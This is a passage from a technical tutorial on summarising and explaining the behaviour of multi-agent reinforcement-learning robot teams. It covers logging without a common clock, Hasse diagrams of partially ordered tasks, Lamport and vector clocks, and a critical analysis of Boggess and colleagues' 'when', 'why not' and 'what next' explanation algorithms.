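| 2022 and 2023 methods, with SEAC | Shared experience | Local | Joint |
| MEASE, with QMIX | Centralised | Local | Joint |
| 2026 method, with SEAC | Shared experience | Local | Separate |
| 2026 method, with IA2C | Local | Local | Separate |

None of these teams acted under a central controller. However, Boggess and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier work was mostly limited to frameworks "where joint policies are learned and executed with full observability". That description fits the definitions in the 2022 and 2023 papers, but not the teams in the experiments. According to the 2022 paper, its method relies only on observed samples, so it needs a joint record but not a joint policy.

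For their 2026 method, Boggess and colleagues assume that agents act without a global clock. However, SEAC trains its agents in a simulator that moves them all forward together, so a shared step counter existed. The method does not use this counter because Boggess and colleagues restricted the explainer's inputs to match conditions in the field.

An engineer can check the three points separately. The inputs of the deployed networks show whether execution is local, and the files saved after training show whether a critic was kept. To check the record, the engineer can test whether two entries from different agents' logs can be put in order.

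### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two runs of the same team may differ, and an explainer may not know exactly what happened in either. This uncertainty has five sources, which need different remedies: random policies, random environments, partial observation, teammates that change during training, and the lack of a common clock.

Whether a team's policies are random depends on the algorithm that trained them. SEAC produces stochastic policies, but agents trained with a value-based algorithm such as QMIX take the action with the highest value, so their policies add no randomness. Logging cannot remove the randomness from future runs, but an agent can log the probability of each available action along with the action it took. Without those probabilities, a summary may present an action as the team's plan when the agent had a 51% chance of taking it and a 49% chance of taking another.

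The environment also adds randomness. In the warehouse, the simulator picks the next requested shelf at random, so even deterministic robots deliver shelves in a different order in each run. A summary that doesn't account for this wrongly presents the effect of random requests as the robots' preference.

The probability of a single transition can also obscure the role of chance in the environment. Suppose the robots visit a state 100 times, and in 30 of those visits a certain joint action completes the task. They may have chosen the action 30 times and always succeeded, or chosen it 60 times and failed half the time. The transition has probability 0.3 in both cases, and the most probable path looks the same. In the first case the robots rarely try the task, while in the second they try it more often but often fail. Recording the chosen actions and their results distinguishes the two cases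 for past runs, but the next result remains uncertain.

Partial observation affects both the agents and the explainer. If each robot logs its observations, the explainer knows what that robot saw, but the robot still had to act without knowing the rest. The explainer can't learn from any log about a fire that no sensor detected. A joint record makes it easy to overlook what each robot didn't know. In the abstract joint model of 2022, the state combines what all the robots detect, so the formula for one robot's action can contain a feature that only another robot detected. The answer "UGV1 waits when the UAV detects the victim" could fit every sample even if UGV1 had no way of knowing what the UAV had detected.

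Teammates also change while they learn. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving target problem, because each agent's best policy shifts whenever the others update theirs. The explainer can avoid this problem by freezing the policies before recording any runs.

Pooling runs from different stages of training can produce a summary that doesn't match the team at any stage. Suppose robot 1 always fights the fire and robot 2 always clears the obstacle in the first 50 runs, and an update then makes them swap for the next 50. In the pooled record, each robot does each task half the time, although their roles were fixed at every stage. Logging each robot's policy version with every run prevents this mistake. Such logging matters most for teams that keep learning after deployment.

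Amato explains that an independent learner's values depend on what its teammates did during training, when they were still exploring. An agent's own critic may therefore give outdated values for its current team, even after the policies are frozen.

### Acting without a common clock

The lack of a common clock is the only source of uncertainty that better logging can remove completely, at least for past runs. Without a common clock, lining up tasks by their position in each log can be misleading. For the four robots whose task sequences are A–D, A–C, B–E and C–E, this method gives the following chart.

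| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | D |
| Robot 2 | A | C |
| Robot 3 | B | E |
| Robot 4 | C | E |

Robots 2 and 4 did task C once, together, but the chart lists it in both of their columns, as if robot 4 did it alone and robot 2 did it alone later.

If the robots act synchronously, a step counter is enough to prevent this. Amato describes a training technique in which each agent stores its own data by run number and step number. Selecting the entries with the same two numbers from every agent's store gives the same data as one joint store. The logs can therefore be in separate files if the numbers match.

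Real robots often do not act in step. Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that robots in real teams make decisions that take different lengths of time to carry out, while the deep learning methods of the time covered only agents that act in step. One formal model for such teams is the MacDec-POMDP, a Dec-POMDP with macro-actions such as "carry this shelf to the goal". *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) defines a macro-action as

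m = ⟨I, π, β⟩

where I says when the agent may start it, π is the low-level policy that carries it out, and β says when it ends. The agent gets a new high-level observation only when the macro-action ends, and then it chooses the next one. If one robot needs 12 steps for each delivery and another needs 7, their third decisions happen at different times.

Asynchronous action and the lack of a shared clock are separate problems. Even if the two delivery robots act asynchronously, the order of their decisions is fully known when they log every decision against the same clock. The order across robots is not fully known when each robot logs only the order of its own tasks, even if they act in step.

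Even with a common clock, a joint table does not suit asynchronous robots. Each row needs an entry for every robot, so a robot in the middle of a macro-action repeats its last observation. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) mentions that Hong and colleagues modified a training method to keep duplicate observations out of its centralised critic. An explainer can avoid the same problem by counting decisions instead of rows, so that a delivery lasting 12 rows counts once rather than 12 times.

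Even clocks that disagree can be useful. Suppose the four robots had logged when they finished each task, in seconds since they were switched on:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A at 40 | D at 90 |
| Robot 2 | A at 55 | C at 100 |
| Robot 3 | B at 10 | E at 80 |
| Robot 4 | C at 70 | E at 130 |

Partners finish a joint task at the same moment, so task A shows that robot 1's clock is 15 seconds behind robot 2's. Task C shows that robot 4's clock is 30 seconds behind robot 2's, and task E shows that robot 3's is 50 seconds behind robot 4's. On robot 2's clock, the team therefore finished A at 55 seconds, B at 90, C at 100, D at 105 and E at 160.

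This correction assumes that the clocks run at the same speed and that joint tasks link all the robots, directly or through other robots. It also needs accurate logged times, because if they could be off by several seconds, the order of C and D would be unknown again.

### Why separate explanations do not add up

The agents' behaviour is connected, so explaining each agent on its own and showing the results side by side fails, even though it would avoid the problem of aligning separate logs.

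Suppose two robots approach a doorway that only one of them can use. Each can go through, wait or take a detour. Call these behaviours x1, x2 and x3 for robot 1 and y1, y2 and y3 for robot 2. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | y1: goes through | y2: waits | y3: detours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1: goes through | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x2: waits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
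| x3: detours | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Robot 1's most likely behaviour is to go through the doorway, with probability 0.5, and the same is true of robot 2. Both statements are correct, but together they suggest that both robots go through, which never happens. Multiplying the two probabilities is even more misleading, because it gives this impossible combination a probability of 0.25, the same as it gives each combination that does occur.

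The example is consistent with local policies. The agents' choices are independent only given their histories, which are correlated because the agents share an environment. Here, whichever robot arrives second sees the other in the doorway and gives way.

Boggess warned in an overview of the research that careless aggregation could "produce behaviors that do not exist". In 2026, Boggess and colleagues used this kind of explanation as their baseline. They drew a graph of each agent's task sequences from 100 runs, showed the graphs side by side and highlighted the most likely sequence in each. They note that these sequences may not match the team's most likely joint behaviour.

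Merged answers to questions have a related fault. The baseline combines the conditions it finds for each agent into one list and cannot mark an order as unknown. For a "when" question in the largest warehouse problem, it gave 267 conditions and presented all of them as certain. The method that tracks unknown order gave 153 and marked every one as uncertain. These figures measure answer length, not error rate, but they show how much unsupported certainty merging can add.

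The explainer can detect the mistake in the doorway example without a clock if it can match logs from the same run. It could then count how often each combination of the robots' sequences occurs, find that x1 and y1 never occur together, and report a combination that does. This becomes harder as the team grows. Nine robots with three possible sequences each have 19,683 combinations, so 100 runs cover less than 1% of them.

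### What each method needs

Before choosing a method, an explainer should also check how the team receives its rewards. The 2023 method by Boggess and colleagues needs individual rewards because it uses them to identify which agents completed a task. If robot 1 completes task D alone but the whole team is rewarded, all four robots appear to have done it together.

This can happen in the standard test environments. QMIX requires a shared reward, so when Christianos and colleagues ran it in environments that reward agents separately, they replaced the individual rewards with their sum. To explain a team trained this way, an engineer has to use changes in each agent's own state to infer which tasks were completed.

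A centralised critic can be unavailable or misleading. SEAC does not have one, and with other algorithms the critic is available only if someone saved it after training. Amato warns that critics that see only the state of the world, and not the agents' histories, can be arbitrarily wrong under partial observation.

Amato's example is a standard problem called Dec-Tiger, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agents can listen for it, which gives them an unreliable clue, or open a door. If they hear the tiger on the left ten times in a row, they have good reason to open the right-hand door, so they can expect a higher reward than before. But a critic that receives only the state has two values, one for each position of the tiger, and listening changes neither. An explainer who relied on this critic would conclude that listening was useless. Critics that receive both the state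 and the histories do not have this bias.

The per-agent values in VDN and QMIX are also easy to misinterpret. VDN adds up one number per agent to get the team value, and Amato notes that these numbers are not estimates of expected return. The explanation "Robot 1 expected a reward of 5" would therefore be false, even if robot 1's network output 5.

Knowing whether a team is CTDE or DTDE only partly answers the question about the critic and helps little with the other assumptions. A DTDE team has no centralised critic, but it may well have a simulator and a joint record, as the IA2C teams of 2026 did. According to Amato, most DTDE algorithms assume that all agents update at the same time on data from the same steps. This requires some shared timing. A CTDE team deployed outside its simulator may have no joint record of what it does there.

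The table lists what each family of methods needs, and its last two rows show what the teams provide. Critic-based tracing uses a centralised critic to find where a run went wrong. Shapley values divide the team's result among the agents, usually by comparing how the team performs with and without each agent.

| | Joint record | Centralised critic | Simulator | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract joint model (2022) | Yes | No | Only to produce runs | Individual |
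| Questions about task sequences (2023) | Yes | No | Yes, and it must restart from recorded joint states | Individual |
| MEASE | Yes, of actions | No | Only to produce runs | Not part of its events |
| Critic-based tracing | Yes | Yes | No | Only to train the critic |
| Shapley values for agents | No | No | Usually, to rerun the team without some agents | A shared reward or other team score |
| Merged single-agent explanations | No | No | Only to produce runs | Individual, or changes of state |
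| Methods for unknown task order (2026) | No | No | Only to produce runs | Individual, plus changes of state |
| **Supplied by a CTDE team?** | Usually in the simulator; in the field only with aligned logs | Often, if saved; not with SEAC | Usually | Shared or individual, depending on the task |
| **Supplied by a DTDE team?** | Only if it runs in a simulator or keeps aligned logs | No | Only if it trained in one or somebody builds one | Shared or individual, depending on the task |

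## Summarising runs when the order of tasks is only partly known

The four robots' logs show the order of some tasks but not others. Robot 1's log lists A before D, so the robot finished them in that order. But the logs don't show whether robot 3 finished B before robots 2 and 4 finished C. An explainer can guess the missing order or show only the order that the logs support. In 2026, Boggess and colleagues chose the second option. Their method combines the logs of one run into a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks have a known order and others do not.

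### From logs to task sequences

The method first reduces the log of each agent i, ωⁱ, to a task sequence, trace(ωⁱ). For example, if robot 2 receives a reward at the step when the obstacle beside it disappears, the method adds "obstacle removed" to robot 2's sequence. An engineer has to define which state changes correspond to which tasks, because this differs between environments.

Task names must match across logs, because the method identifies a joint task only by finding the same name in two sequences. They must also be specific. If every fire is called "fire", and robots 1 and 3 put out fires at opposite ends of the map, the method merges the two events into one joint task. Adding each fire's position to its name prevents this.

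### Building the diagram

The algorithm begins with a single node called "start" and adds one robot's task sequence at a time. For each task, it looks for an existing node and adds the robot to it, or creates a new node if it finds none. It then draws an arrow to this node from the robot's previous task, or from "start" if this is the robot's first.

| Sequence added | Change to the nodes | New arrows |
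|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: A, D | Creates A and D | start → A, A → D |
| Robot 2: A, C | Joins A, creates C | A → C |
| Robot 3: B, E | Creates B and E | start → B, B → E |
| Robot 4: C, E | Joins C and E | start → C, C → E |

The last step, called transitive reduction, removes any arrow whose two nodes are also connected by another path. For example, the arrow from the start to C is redundant because the path start → A → C exists. Six arrows remain: start–A, start–B, A–C, A–D, B–E and C–E. A graph without cycles has exactly one transitive reduction, so the result is the same whichever robot the algorithm begins with.

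The finished diagram has three paths, shown here with the robots in brackets:

- start → A (1, 2) → D (1)
- start → A (1, 2) → C (2, 4) → E (3, 4)
- start → B (3) → E (3, 4)

Task C now appears once, with both its robots, but it appeared twice when the logs were lined up by position. Boggess and colleagues also convert diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, which are probably easier for an operator to read. In this example, the assignments and ordering rules fit into one table.

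| Task | Robots | Came after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | – |
| B | 3 | – |
| C | 2 and 4 | A |
| D | 1 | A |
| E | 3 and 4 | B and C |

The heading is "came after" because a single run cannot show that one task "must precede" another, which is how Boggess and colleagues define an arrow. Here, the arrow from A to C means only that robot 2 finished A before C in this run. It might do them in the opposite order in the next run.

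For N agents and |T| tasks, the worst-case running time grows as N·|T|² + |T|⁴. The N·|T|² term covers the construction, which processes N sequences of up to |T| tasks and may search |T| nodes for each task. The |T|⁴ term covers the reduction, which may check |T|² arrows and follow up to |T|² arrows for each one. With 4 warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the terms are 1,444 and 130,321. Boggess and colleagues processed 100 runs in under a second in all four test worlds.

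Extra robots therefore add little computation, while in a joint model each extra robot multiplies the number of possible joint states. In a run of 1,000 tasks with about one arrow each, checking every task takes roughly two million steps. The bound for 1,000 tasks is much higher, at 10¹² steps, because it assumes an arrow between almost every pair of tasks, although each log entry adds at most one arrow.

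### The orders that remain possible

Five tasks can come in 120 orders, and 11 of them fit the logs. Without D, there are three possible orders, B-A-C-E, A-B-C-E and A-C-B-E, because E has to come after A, B and C, and C has to come after A. D can go anywhere after A, which allows three positions in the first of these orders and four in each of the others, for a total of 11.

The diagram shows that A came before C, D and E, and that B and C came before E. This gives the order of five of the ten pairs of tasks. The order of the other five is unknown, including B relative to C and D relative to C.

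B comes before C in seven of the 11 orders. The probability that B came before C would be 64% if all 11 orders were equally likely, but the logs contain no evidence that they are. Adding the finishing times from the previous section, corrected for the robots' different clocks, leaves only the order A, B, C, D, E.

Missing data increases the number of possible orders. If robot 4's log had lost its entry for C, the arrow from C to E would disappear and 20 orders would be possible. The remaining arrows would still be correct, but the diagram would wrongly show robot 2 doing C alone.

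Filtering can also lose the order of tasks. For large teams, Boggess and colleagues suggest restricting the input to the relevant robots and applying task filters while extracting the sequences. Suppose an operator cares about every task except C. If the explainer removes C before building the diagram, A and E become unordered, because C was the only link between them. It is safer to build the full diagram, then replace C with an arrow from A to E.

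### Lamport's "happened before"

Computer scientists faced the same problem decades earlier with networks of computers. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that communicate by sending messages, and defined a relation called "happened before", written →. It is the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

- if a comes before b in the same process, then a → b;
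- if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b;
- if a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In Lamport's sense, concurrent events need not take place at the same moment.

The Hasse diagram follows the same logic, with each robot's log as a process and each joint task as a simultaneous exchange of messages. When robots 2 and 4 complete C together, every task that either robot finished before C comes before every task that the other finishes after C.

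Lamport also showed how to number events so that a has a smaller number than b whenever a → b. Each process keeps a counter, increases it between events and attaches it to its messages, and a process that receives a higher number moves its own counter past it. If the four robots use this method and partners in a joint task compare counters, A and B get the number 1, C and D get 2, and E gets 3. These numbers put B before D, although the logs don't show which came first. Lamport notes that many complete orders are compatible with the same events, which uniquely determine only the partial order. An arbitrary complete order is useful when computers only have to agree on whose turn it is, but an explainer who sorted the robots' tasks by these numbers would be reporting some of the order without evidence.

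Vector clocks avoid this problem by using one counter per participant. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses them to monitor teams of language-model agents. Each agent's clock records how many of every other agent's events lie in its past. Every message carries the sender's clock, and the receiver merges that clock into its own.

Robots could do the same by exchanging clocks when they finish a joint task and keeping the larger value for each robot. After C, the clocks of robots 2 and 4 would both be (1, 2, 0, 1), meaning one event by robot 1, two by robot 2, none by robot 3 and one by robot 4. Robot 3's clock after B would be (0, 0, 1, 0). Neither clock is at least as large as the other in every position, so the order of B and C is unknown, as in the Hasse diagram. Vector clocks have the advantage that any message can carry them. If robot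 3 had sent its clock to robot 2 after finishing B, and robot 2 had received it before finishing C, the clocks would show that B came first, leaving seven possible orders instead of 11.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither can causally affect the other. This makes sense when processes influence each other only through messages, but robots also influence each other through the world they share. In the search-and-rescue run from 2022, for example, the drone's task sequence was victim, fire. UGV1's was just the obstacle, and UGV2's was victim, obstacle. A Hasse diagram built from these sequences has arrows from the victim to the fire and from the victim to the obstacle, and leaves the fire and the obstacle unordered. Yet the obstacle blocked the way to the fire, so the team had to remove it first.

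A missing arrow in the diagram therefore means only that the logs do not establish which task came first. It is not evidence that the tasks were independent or that the team could have done them in either order. An explainer who knows the map can add the arrow from the obstacle to the fire, preferably in a different colour to show that it comes from the map and not the logs.

### What "correct" and "complete" guarantee

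Boggess and colleagues prove that their algorithm always produces a correct and complete summary of a run. Both terms have narrow definitions. Take a path ρ through the diagram and keep only the tasks that agent i performed, and call the result ρⁱ. Then the diagram is

- correct if, for every path ρ and every agent i, ρⁱ is empty or its tasks are in the same order as in trace(ωⁱ);
- complete if, for every agent i, there is a path ρ with ρⁱ = trace(ωⁱ).

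In the example, the path A → C → E reduces to A for robot 1, A then C for robot 2, E for robot 3, and C then E for robot 4, all of which agree with the logs. The diagram is also complete, because the same path contains the full sequences of robots 2 and 4, A → D contains robot 1's, and B → E contains robot 3's.

The proof of correctness is by contradiction. Suppose a path contains two of an agent's tasks in the wrong order. On a path, the task at the earlier node must have happened first, but the agent's log has them the other way round, which is impossible.

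For completeness, the proof observes that the algorithm draws an arrow between every two consecutive tasks in each log, so each agent's sequence starts out as a path. The reduction deletes an arrow only if another path connects the same nodes, so a path for the sequence survives. (The published proof skips a detail here. The replacement path must not contain additional tasks by the same agent, or ρⁱ would no longer equal its sequence. It can't contain any, because such a task would lie between two consecutive entries in the agent's log.)

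The correctness proof treats every path as a sequence in time, which is valid only if each node stands for one moment. Partners must therefore finish a joint task at the same time, which Boggess and colleagues state as an assumption. Suppose instead that robot 4 finished its part of C at 30 seconds and E at 40, while robot 2 finished A at 50 and its part of C at 60. The four task sequences and the diagram would be the same as before. The path A → C → E would put A before E, although E came first, and a reader could not detect the error from the diagram.

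Each node must also stand for a single event, so no task may recur in a run. If a robot's sequence is A, B, A, the algorithm draws an arrow from A to B and then, because A already has a node, another from B back to A. These arrows form a cycle in which each task precedes the other, so the graph is no longer a partial order. The theorem does not list this condition, which warehouse robots would violate if they delivered the same shelf twice.

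Numbering the repetitions as A1 and A2 solves the problem for tasks that a robot does alone, but joint tasks are harder. If one robot's sequence is A, B, A and its partner's is A, the engineer cannot tell from the logs whether they worked together the first time or the second. The engineer then needs extra data, such as a record of which other robots were nearby.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the diagram agrees with each robot's log separately. A diagram can therefore include an invented order between different robots' tasks and still be correct and complete by the definitions above. The single chain A → B → C → D → E meets both definitions because every robot's tasks appear on it in the right order. So do B → A → D → C → E and the other nine orders that fit the logs. Four separate chains, one per robot, would also meet them, even though they show none of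 the cooperation.

The algorithm has a stronger property than its theorem states. The diagram has a path from one task to another exactly when the first comes earlier in all 11 possible orders. Every arrow comes from some robot's log, so it holds in every order that fits the logs, and if no path connects two tasks, the logs allow either order. An engineer who changes the algorithm should check that this property still holds, because a diagram could lose it and still meet the definitions of correct and complete.

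### Diagram sizes and the baseline

Boggess and colleagues compared the size of their Hasse diagrams with that of their baseline, a set of separate graphs of each agent's task sequences over 100 runs. The table gives the average size of one diagram and the size of the baseline. For IA2C, the foraging and warehouse rows use the smaller problems.

| World (agents, tasks) | Training | Diagram: nodes | Diagram: arrows | Baseline: nodes | Baseline: arrows |
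|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | SEAC | 8 | 7.88 | 534 | 525 |
| Foraging (9, 9) | SEAC | 10 | 10.83 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse (4, 19) | SEAC | 20 | 19 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure plate (7, 6) | SEAC | 7 | 6 | 265 | 258 |
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | IA2C | 8 | 7.79 | 350 | 341 |
| Foraging (5, 5) | IA2C | 6 | 5.62 | 151 | 146 |
| Warehouse (3, 4) | IA2C | 5 | 4 | 69 | 66 |
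| Pressure plate (7, 6) | IA2C | 7 | 6 | 107 | 100 |

The diagrams are much smaller than the baseline, but the comparison is uneven because each diagram covers one run and the baseline covers 100. In search and rescue with SEAC, all 100 runs produced different diagrams. Showing them all would take 800 nodes and 788 arrows, more than the baseline's 534 and 525. For a single run, the diagram is modestly smaller than separate chains for each robot. In the four-robot example, it needs six nodes and six arrows instead of 12 nodes and eight arrows.

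A diagram always has one node for each task plus one for the start, so the number of nodes doesn't depend on how the team behaves. The baseline grows as the agents' sequences become more varied. In search and rescue, the IA2C team's baseline has 350 nodes and the SEAC team's has 534, which suggests that the IA2C agents varied their sequences less. The average diagrams of the two teams are almost the same size.

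A small diagram can also mean that little is known. The warehouse diagram has 19 arrows for 19 tasks, so each task has exactly one arrow pointing to it. Since one robot can complete a delivery alone, the diagram is presumably four separate chains, with no known order between different robots' deliveries. If the robots made 5, 5, 5 and 4 deliveries, about 2.9 billion orders would fit the logs. The share of task pairs with a known order would better measure how informative a diagram is. In the four-robot example, it is five out of ten.

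### Choosing a run to show

A Hasse diagram describes one run, but a policy summary should describe what the team usually does. Boggess and colleagues propose summarising likely future behaviour by simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one.

Summarising runs by their most frequent diagram works only if diagrams repeat. In search and rescue with nine agents, each of the 100 diagrams occurred once, so all were tied for most frequent. A larger sample would not help much, because probably no single diagram describes even 5% of all runs. If one did, the chance of seeing it no more than once in 100 runs would be about 4%. Presenting any of these diagrams as the team's usual plan would therefore be misleading.

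Boggess and colleagues emphasise that the 100 diagrams had only six distinct numbers of arrows, and conclude that the runs fall into a small number of structural types. But diagrams with the same number of arrows can allow very different numbers of task orders. If a team completes seven tasks one after another, and each task shares a robot with the next, the diagram is a chain of seven arrows and only one order fits. If seven robots complete one task each, the diagram has seven arrows from the start and all 5,040 orders fit. Grouping runs by their number of arrows would put these two runs in the same type.

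Part of the diversity comes from the robots' names, because two diagrams count as different if robot 5 fights the fire in one and robot 6 in the other. An operator may not care which ground robot fights the fire. Replacing the names with types, such as "drone" and "ground robot", before comparing the diagrams would make some of them identical, and the most frequent diagram might then be a meaningful summary.

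The explainer can also count facts about pairs of tasks instead of whole diagrams. If the rescue came before the fire in 70 of 100 runs, after it in 5, and in an unknown order in the other 25, the explainer can report that the team finished the rescue first in at least 70 and at most 95 runs. This separates uncertainty about the order within a run, which affects 25 runs here, from variation in the order between runs. The two are easy to confuse. Boggess and colleagues write that branches in a diagram represent nondeterminism in task order, but a branch in the diagram of a single run shows only that the order can't be determined from the logs. Variation between runs can be seen only by comparing several diagrams.

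Seven tasks have 21 pairs, so the counts fit on a page. An explainer should not combine them into a new plan, because the majorities can conflict. If three runs have the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A precedes B in two of them, B precedes C in two, and C precedes A in two, so no order satisfies all three majorities. For a concrete example to go with the counts, the explainer can pick the recorded run whose order matches the others on the most pairs. Its diagram will then show a combination that the team actually produced.

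### A similar graph for language-model agents

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure, called a cooperation graph, to record the work of a team of language-model agents. Its nodes are actions and their recorded outputs, such as messages, plans and code, and its arrows show which action produced, used or checked which output. The graph has no cycles, and every node has a logical time that increases along the arrows, as in Lamport's numbering.

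Repeated interactions get separate nodes, so an agent can do A, B and then A again without creating a cycle. The arrows also carry more information than those in a Hasse diagram. An arrow from a plan to the action that used it records a dependency, while the arrow from A to C in the robots' diagram records only that one task came earlier. This information is available for software agents because a system logs their messages and files, but not for robots that never exchange anything.

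Zhang and colleagues argue that even this graph is not enough for an audit, because it omits the team's remaining work and who is responsible for it. They add a graph of obligations and a map that links each obligation to the recorded actions and evidence. In their controlled tests, agents that received automatic diagnoses based on this full record, and had to repair the faults, scored 0.789 out of 1 on the final task. Agents with the same record but no feedback scored 0.638, below the 0.671 of the best of four simpler systems, so the benefit came from using the record to diagnose and repair faults.

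The Hasse diagram has the same gap, because it contains only completed tasks. If a fifth robot had spent the whole run stuck behind a wall, its task sequence would be empty, so it would not appear in the diagram. A fire that nobody put out would be missing too. An operator deciding where to send help needs to know about both, so the explainer should print a list of unfinished tasks and idle robots next to the diagram.

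## Answering "when", "why not" and "what next" with the uncertainty stated

An operator who has a diagram of the team's work may still want to know when robots 2 and 4 do task C, why they are not doing it, or what the team does afterwards. In 2026, Boggess and colleagues published an algorithm for each of these questions. The algorithms take the Hasse diagrams of many simulated runs and put the answer into a sentence template, which uses "must" for conditions that the logs establish and "may" for conditions whose order is unknown.

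The centralised method of 2022 answered similar questions from joint states, which recorded what all the robots detected at the same moment. Separate logs can't provide joint states, so the new algorithms use completed tasks instead. Their answers describe the order in which the team completes tasks, not what a robot detected before it acted.

### "When do robots 2 and 4 do C?"

The explainer first uses knowledge of the tasks to choose the relevant features. For this question, Boggess and colleagues suggest features for whether each of the two robots has completed C and whether the team has completed tasks that might have to come before C. In the running example, the five features are whether robot 2 has done C, whether robot 4 has done C, and one each for whether the team has done A, B and D. A task left out at this step cannot appear in the answer.

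The algorithm then finds C in each diagram and collects every task with a path to or from C. Boggess and colleagues call the result a partial comparability graph. In the example, it contains A, which comes before C, and E, which comes after. B and D have no path to or from C, so each could have come before or after C.

The algorithm records these two tasks in an uncertainty dictionary. For each run, the dictionary lists the features whose timing relative to the queried task is unknown. The entry for this run is "B done, D done".

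Next, the algorithm turns each node of the diagram into a row of ones and zeros. A feature gets a 1 if it is true somewhere along a path to that node. Features in the uncertainty dictionary also get a 1, so that the algorithm doesn't underestimate what C depends on. The table shows one way to do this, and an asterisk marks each 1 that comes from the dictionary.

| Node | Robot 2 did C | Robot 4 did C | A done | B done | D done |
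|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1* | 1* |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finally, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm looks for the shortest formula that is true for the target and false for the other nodes. If the formula keeps all five features, the answer is: "Robots 2 and 4 must both complete C, and the team must complete A. B and D may also need to be completed." Two of the three "must" conditions only repeat the question. The new information is that A must be completed first, and that B and D may also need to be.

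### Choices that the pseudocode leaves open

This answer has the same form as the example Boggess and colleagues give, but two engineers who follow the pseudocode could get different answers from the same logs.

Five features allow 32 combinations, and only six of them are in the table. The pseudocode does not specify what to do with the other 26. If they count as non-targets, C's row is the only target, there is nothing to merge it with, and all five features stay in the formula. If Quine-McCluskey may use them freely, which is the usual rule for combinations that never occur, two features are enough. There are then three equally short formulas:

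- robot 2 did C, and D is done;
- robot 4 did C, and D is done;
- B and D are done.

None of them contains A, the only task that comes before C in the logs. The published example keeps all its features. An engineer would get the same result by counting unseen combinations as non-targets, but Boggess and colleagues do not state this rule.

Tasks after C cause another problem. By the time the team reaches E, robots 2 and 4 have already done C, so E's row in the table differs from C's only in the last column. That difference comes from the encoding. The order of D and E is also unknown, but D gets a 1 at C and a 0 at E because the dictionary covers only uncertainty relative to C. An engineer could reasonably apply the dictionary to the whole diagram instead, since it has one entry per diagram, not one per node. The rows for C and E would then be identical, and no formula could separate them.

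The simplest remedy is to leave out every node after the queried task, because the question is about what happens before it. Unseen combinations must also count as non-targets. Otherwise the shortest formula is just "robot 2 did C" or "robot 4 did C".

Combining several runs involves more choices. Suppose B came before C in one run, and in another the order is unknown. Both runs give B a 1, so the formula is the same, but the template has to use either "must" or "may". "May" is the safe choice, since "must" would mean that B came before C in every run. Now suppose that in a third run B came after C. B gets a 0 there, Quine-McCluskey merges that row with the others, and B drops out of the answer. This is correct, because the third run proves that C does not always need B.

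Quine-McCluskey also becomes useful when runs are combined. For one run, it only returns what the diagram already shows. But suppose a building has two blocked entrances, and in every run the team clears at least one of them before it rescues the victim. Neither entrance is a "must", but the formula "north entrance or south entrance" holds in every run. Boggess and colleagues describe only "must" and "may" wordings, so an engineer would have to add "at least one of".

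### "Why don't robots 2 and 4 do C?"

A "why not" question includes a condition, such as "when only A is done". The algorithm treats this condition as the target and the nodes where robots 2 and 4 completed C as non-targets, then looks for what distinguishes the target from the non-targets.

With the features A, B and D, the condition is 100 and the successful case is 111. The difference is that B and D are missing, so the answer is that B and D may need to be completed first. For the same question about their own example, Boggess and colleagues get the answer that B may need to be completed. (If Quine-McCluskey may use unseen combinations freely, it needs only one of the two differences, so it reports either B or D and omits the other.)

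In the running example, the answer depends entirely on encoding unknowns as 1. If the algorithm encoded them as 0, the successful case would be 100, the same as the condition, and there would be no difference to report. The correct answer would then be that the logs do not show any task the robots were waiting for.

Encoding unknowns as 1 can still be a sensible policy. If B is necessary and the explanation omits it, the operator may send robots 2 and 4 to C too early. If the explanation says B may be necessary and it isn't, the operator loses only the time spent checking. That checking is worthwhile for two possible conditions but not for a hundred.

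### "What happens after C?"

The third algorithm finds the queried task in each diagram and lists its immediate successors as certain. It lists tasks with no path to or from the queried task as uncertain. For C, E is certain and B and D are uncertain, so the answer is that the team completes E after C and may also complete B and D. The algorithm needs neither features nor Quine-McCluskey.

This answer is correct about what comes after C, but not about what comes immediately next. With the robots' clocks corrected, the team finished B at 90 seconds, C at 100, D at 105 and E at 160. D, which the answer lists as uncertain, came next after C. E came later, and B was already finished. The distinction is easy to miss because the explanations in the user study presented tasks that were certain as those that "will be completed next".

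The algorithm also leaves out tasks that certainly come later but not immediately. For the question "What happens after A?", it lists C and D as certain and B as uncertain. E is on neither list, although in the logs the team finished it after A. Following the arrows to the end of the diagram would fix this.

Combining runs causes a more serious problem, because the algorithm adds the successors from each run to the same list. Suppose robot 4 goes from C to E in 99 runs and from C to another task, F, in one. The answer is then that the team completes E and F after C, without showing that F followed only once. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues reported the most frequent action, but their 2026 algorithm keeps no counts.

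### How long the answers were

Boggess and colleagues measured answer length for teams trained with SEAC and IA2C, using 100 runs of each team. They counted features in the formula for "when" questions and tasks for "what" questions. The baseline of merged single-agent explanations has no uncertain conditions, so the table has one number for it.

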